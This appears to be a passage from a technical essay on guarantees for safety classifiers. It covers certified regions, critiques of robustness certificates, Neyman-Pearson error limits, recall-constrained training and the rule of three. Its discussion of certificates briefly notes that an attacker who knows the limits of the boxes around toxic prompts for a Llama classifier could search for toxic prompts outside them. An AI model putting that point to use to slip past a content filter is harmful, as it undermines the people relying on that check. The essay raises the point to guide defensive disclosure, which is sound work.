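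Some forecasters may accept even more false alarms. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, analysed data from a project that tries to predict state-led mass killings. Only 60 of the 6,365 observations preceded a mass killing. They suggest that 20 per cent is a reasonable limit on missed killings if political scientists want false alarms in at most 40 per cent of the cases with no killing. At those rates, a classifier would raise about 2,500 false alarms and 48 correct ones on this data. These alarms could help an organisation decide which countries to watch, but they would be little help in deciding where to intervene.

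### What lies outside the proof

The proof covers only inputs in the region X, so a toxic message outside X has no guarantee, even if its toxicity is obvious to a reader. The single box that Kezins and colleagues drew for their Llama classifier did not contain about three quarters of new toxic prompts.

The proof also begins with the numbers that reach the network. If a sensor reads 2 per cent too high, an inner point of length 1 arrives with length 1.02 and is no longer in X. Proving the property for a ball of radius 1.02 would cover this fault, but probably at some cost in accuracy. If the step before the network is linear, so that x = As + c for a raw reading s, the first layer can absorb it:

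W₁x + b₁ = (W₁A)s + (W₁c + b₁)

The engineer can then prove the property for a region of raw readings. A camera's processing or a language model's backbone is not linear, so it needs separate bounds.

Labeling mistakes cause a different problem, and no calculation on the network's weights can reveal them. If annotators mark harmless messages as toxic, a region drawn around the toxic examples will include harmless ones, and the proof guarantees that the network flags them. If they mark toxic messages as harmless, the region may leave out that kind of message altogether.

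A correct label can still lead to harm. A correct diagnosis may lead to a treatment that does more harm than the slow-growing tumour, and a correct malware alarm may make a program delete a file that a hospital depends on. The safety property limits the classifier's score, so someone has to assess separately what people and machines do with the label.

### Whether certificates give a false sense of security

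Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that today's certificates may amount to security theatre. They focus mainly on certificates for single inputs, which prove that no change smaller than some radius alters the label. Such a certificate does not show that the label is correct. An input that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate for its wrong label, and a classifier that gives every input the same label can certify all of them.

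A threshold condition on a fixed region avoids part of this criticism. The engineer decides in advance that every point of X must get the sensitive label, so no point of X can have a certificate for the other label. But a constant classifier that always outputs the sensitive label still meets the condition, so a certificate has to be reported with the accuracy on the other class.

They also object that an attacker need not measure changes the way the certificate does. Suppose a certificate covers every change of Euclidean length below 0.15 in 40 dimensions. Changing every coordinate by 0.024 gives a change of length 0.024 × √40 ≈ 0.152, which the certificate does not cover, even though no coordinate has moved far. Rotating or shifting an image slightly can change the pixel values even more. A guarantee over a fixed region X covers any altered input that is still in X, however large the change.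 Rotating an inner point keeps it in X, since rotation preserves length. For images, an engineer would have to include rotated versions in the region.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that an attacker can use certificates to learn where not to search, and recommend showing them only to people with trusted access to the model. This conflicts with letting third parties check the proof. The risk seems small for the spheres, where X contains the whole class and an attacker has nothing to find. The risk is real for the boxes around toxic prompts, because someone who knows the boxes' limits can look for a toxic prompt outside them. In such a case, it would be sensible to give the file to an auditor but not to the public.

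Cullen and colleagues themselves raise the strongest objection to their argument, that partial protection is still better than none. They answer that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other defences. They support this mainly by analogy with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about personal data that companies can use in advertising. This is a reasonable worry about how people describe certificates, but it does not weaken the proofs. They also acknowledge that the label cannot change if an attacker is known to stay within the certified limit.

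Verification researchers have been working on several of these weaknesses. Soletskyi and Dalrymple certify a whole class at once because they consider regions relevant to safety too large to treat as small perturbations. Casadio and colleagues' measure of captured sentences and Murray's rounding margin also help close the gap between a proof and its use. None of this work deals with wrong labels or with what happens after classification.

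### Limiting an error rate instead

Neyman–Pearson classification, which limits the error rate on the sensitive class to a chosen level α, gives a different kind of guarantee. Cannon, Howse and colleagues gave the first theoretical analysis of how to learn such a classifier from examples, and Scott and Nowak extended it. The basic method starts with a fixed collection of classifiers, keeps those whose observed error rate on the sensitive class is at most α plus a small tolerance, and picks the one with the fewest observed errors on the other class. With high probability, its true error rate on the sensitive class is only slightly above α, and its true error rate on the other class is only slightly above the best possible in the collection.

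The guarantee holds with high probability and cannot be made certain. Scott and Nowak explain that an unlucky training sample, however improbable, can lead to an arbitrarily bad classifier. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) likewise calls a limit that holds with high probability the best one can hope for, since nobody can observe the true error rates.

The method does have a practical advantage over weighting the two errors by how serious each one is, because it does not require knowing how common each class is. Scott and Nowak give the example of a cancer research institution, where the share of patients with the disease is probably much higher than in the general population. Faults are probably overrepresented in machine data too, because engineers often have to cause them deliberately to get any examples.

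Adjusting the threshold until the observed error rate equals α, the obvious method, often leaves the true error rate above α. Tong and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points, with the sensitive class centred at 0 and the other class at 2, and adjusted the threshold on each until at most 5 per cent of the sensitive points were misclassified. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5 per cent. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2025) gives a similar figure of around 50 per cent for methods that control the error only on average.

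Tong and colleagues' remedy works with any classifier that produces a score:

1. Train the classifier on half of the sensitive examples and all of the others.
2. Calculate the scores of the n sensitive examples held back, and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Use the k-th score as the threshold, where k is the smallest number for which the probability of a true error rate above α is at most δ.

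They prove that this probability is no more than the chance of getting at least k heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1 − α. With n = 250 and both α and δ equal to 5 per cent, k is 244. At most six of the 250 held-back examples may therefore score above the threshold, so guaranteeing a rate of at most 5 per cent requires an observed rate of at most 2.4 per cent.

The guarantee limits errors on the sensitive class but, like the semidefinite certificate, does not show that the classifier does as well as it could on the other class. Tong and colleagues say that proving this would take assumptions about the data. According to *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015), if the limit α must hold strictly with high probability, methods that choose a classifier by minimising its observed errors cannot guarantee that the error on the other class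 approaches the best possible value as the data grow. Scott and Nowak get a result for both classes by allowing the error on the sensitive class to exceed α slightly.

### Training for a fixed recall

The threshold can be set during training. Eban, Schain and colleagues (2016), in *Scalable Learning of Non-Decomposable Objectives*, trained classifiers to have the highest precision at a required recall, or the highest recall at a required precision. In their opening example, the most accurate straight line dividing a set of points is right 90 per cent of the time, but moving it until recall reaches 95 per cent lowers precision to 50 per cent. A line chosen for that recall from the start has a precision of about 65 per cent. This is also why the semidefinite method puts its bound into training instead of shifting the bias at the end.

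Recall is a count, so it changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient. Eban and colleagues replace each mistake with the hinge loss, which is 0 for an example on the correct side by a margin of at least 1 and grows steadily as the example moves the other way. The hinge loss is at least 1 for every mistake, so the total is never less than the number of mistakes. For a required recall β, they minimise

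L⁻ + λ(β + L⁺/n − 1)

where L⁺ and L⁻ are the total hinge losses on the sensitive and other classes, n is the number of sensitive examples, and λ is a multiplier that rises while the requirement is not met.

If the term in brackets is at most 0, the recall on the training data is at least β. As with the semidefinite bound, there can be a gap between the guaranteed recall and the actual recall. Suppose 99 of 100 sensitive examples are classified correctly with zero hinge loss, and the last is on the wrong side of the boundary by 9. Its hinge loss is 10, so the method can confirm a recall of only 90 per cent when the actual recall is 99 per cent.

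Eban and colleagues prove that their updates converge when the losses are convex, so the proof does not cover deep networks. Their requirement also applies only to the training examples. A user who needs a limit on future errors still has to test the finished classifier on new data or set its threshold with Tong's method.

### What an error-free test shows

Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on n fresh examples of the sensitive class. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) for small p. That chance falls to 5 per cent when np reaches 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. With 95 per cent confidence, the error rate is therefore at most about

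3/n

*Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule is common in medicine, where a trial may end with no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 and warns against concluding from zero cases that a drug does not cause the effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance calls for the rule, although the result can make an unseen side effect look more frequent than it is. The rule gives only an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower.

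The same calculation gives the smallest sample that Tong's method can use. For a 5 per cent error rate at 95 per cent confidence, the method needs at least 59 held-back examples, and 3/59 is just over 5 per cent.

Gilmer and colleagues tested 10 million random points on the inner sphere and found no errors, which limits the error rate there to 3 × 10⁻⁷. Under that limit, a service that handled a billion random inner points a year could make up to 300 mistakes. This is a strong result for random inputs, but an attack still found errors.

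Larger tests soon become impractical. Gilmer and colleagues estimated the error rate of one of their networks with squared activations at about 10⁻²⁰, although 325 of its 500 coefficients were wrong. Confirming a rate that low by random testing would take 3 × 10²⁰ points, or nearly 10 million years at a million points per second. (A caption in the same paper gives the rate as 10⁻¹¹, which would take 300 billion points.) Checking the 500 coefficients immediately shows whether the network makes any errors.

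For Soletskyi and Dalrymple's network, finding no errors at about 128 inner points would only limit the inner error rate to 2.3 per cent, while the certificate lowers that limit to zero.

### When to use each guarantee, and how to combine them

A statistical limit is the better choice when inputs arrive at random from a stable source and the user can tolerate a small error rate. It works for networks of any size and for classes that no formula defines, and it needs only fresh, correctly labelled examples. Rava and Gang's limits on both error rates still hold if the source changes so that the sensitive class becomes more or less common, but not if the inputs within a class change. A hospital could therefore keep the same thresholds during an outbreak, but would have to recalibrate them after switching scanners.

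A proof is better when an opponent chooses the inputs or when a single mistake would do too much harm, but it requires a region that contains the class and a network small enough to bound.

The proof covers every input in X but doesn't show how much of the sensitive class lies in X, which the sampling test estimates. If n fresh members of the class all fall inside X, then with 95 per cent confidence at least a share 1 − 3/n of the class is in X, and the certified network labels all of that share correctly. With 3,000 examples, recall is at least 99.9 per cent. Testing the classifier itself on 3,000 examples without a mistake would give the same figure, so the proof doesn't improve the estimate of recall on random inputs. It does protect against an adversary who chooses inputs within X. The sampling test also doesn't involve the network, so its result holds for every network later certified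 on X, provided the engineer fixed X before drawing the sample.

The other class has no proof, so the natural substitute is a statistical limit on its error rate. Testing Soletskyi and Dalrymple's network on 10,000 new outer points, separate from those used to choose the best training run, would estimate its error rate on outer points to within one percentage point.

An engineer could also reduce the harm from false alarms by adding an "undecided" label, as Rava and Gang do. Scores above 0 would still mean "other", so the certificate would guarantee that no input in X gets that label. Inputs scoring just below 0 would be labelled "undecided" and go to a person, and only those with lower scores would be labelled "sensitive". The engineer could then use a calibration sample to set the lower threshold, limiting how many members of the other class are wrongly labelled "sensitive". Some inputs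 in X might be labelled "undecided", so the guarantee would change from "always labelled sensitive" to "never labelled other". That weaker guarantee may be enough for a screening system with people available to check doubtful cases.
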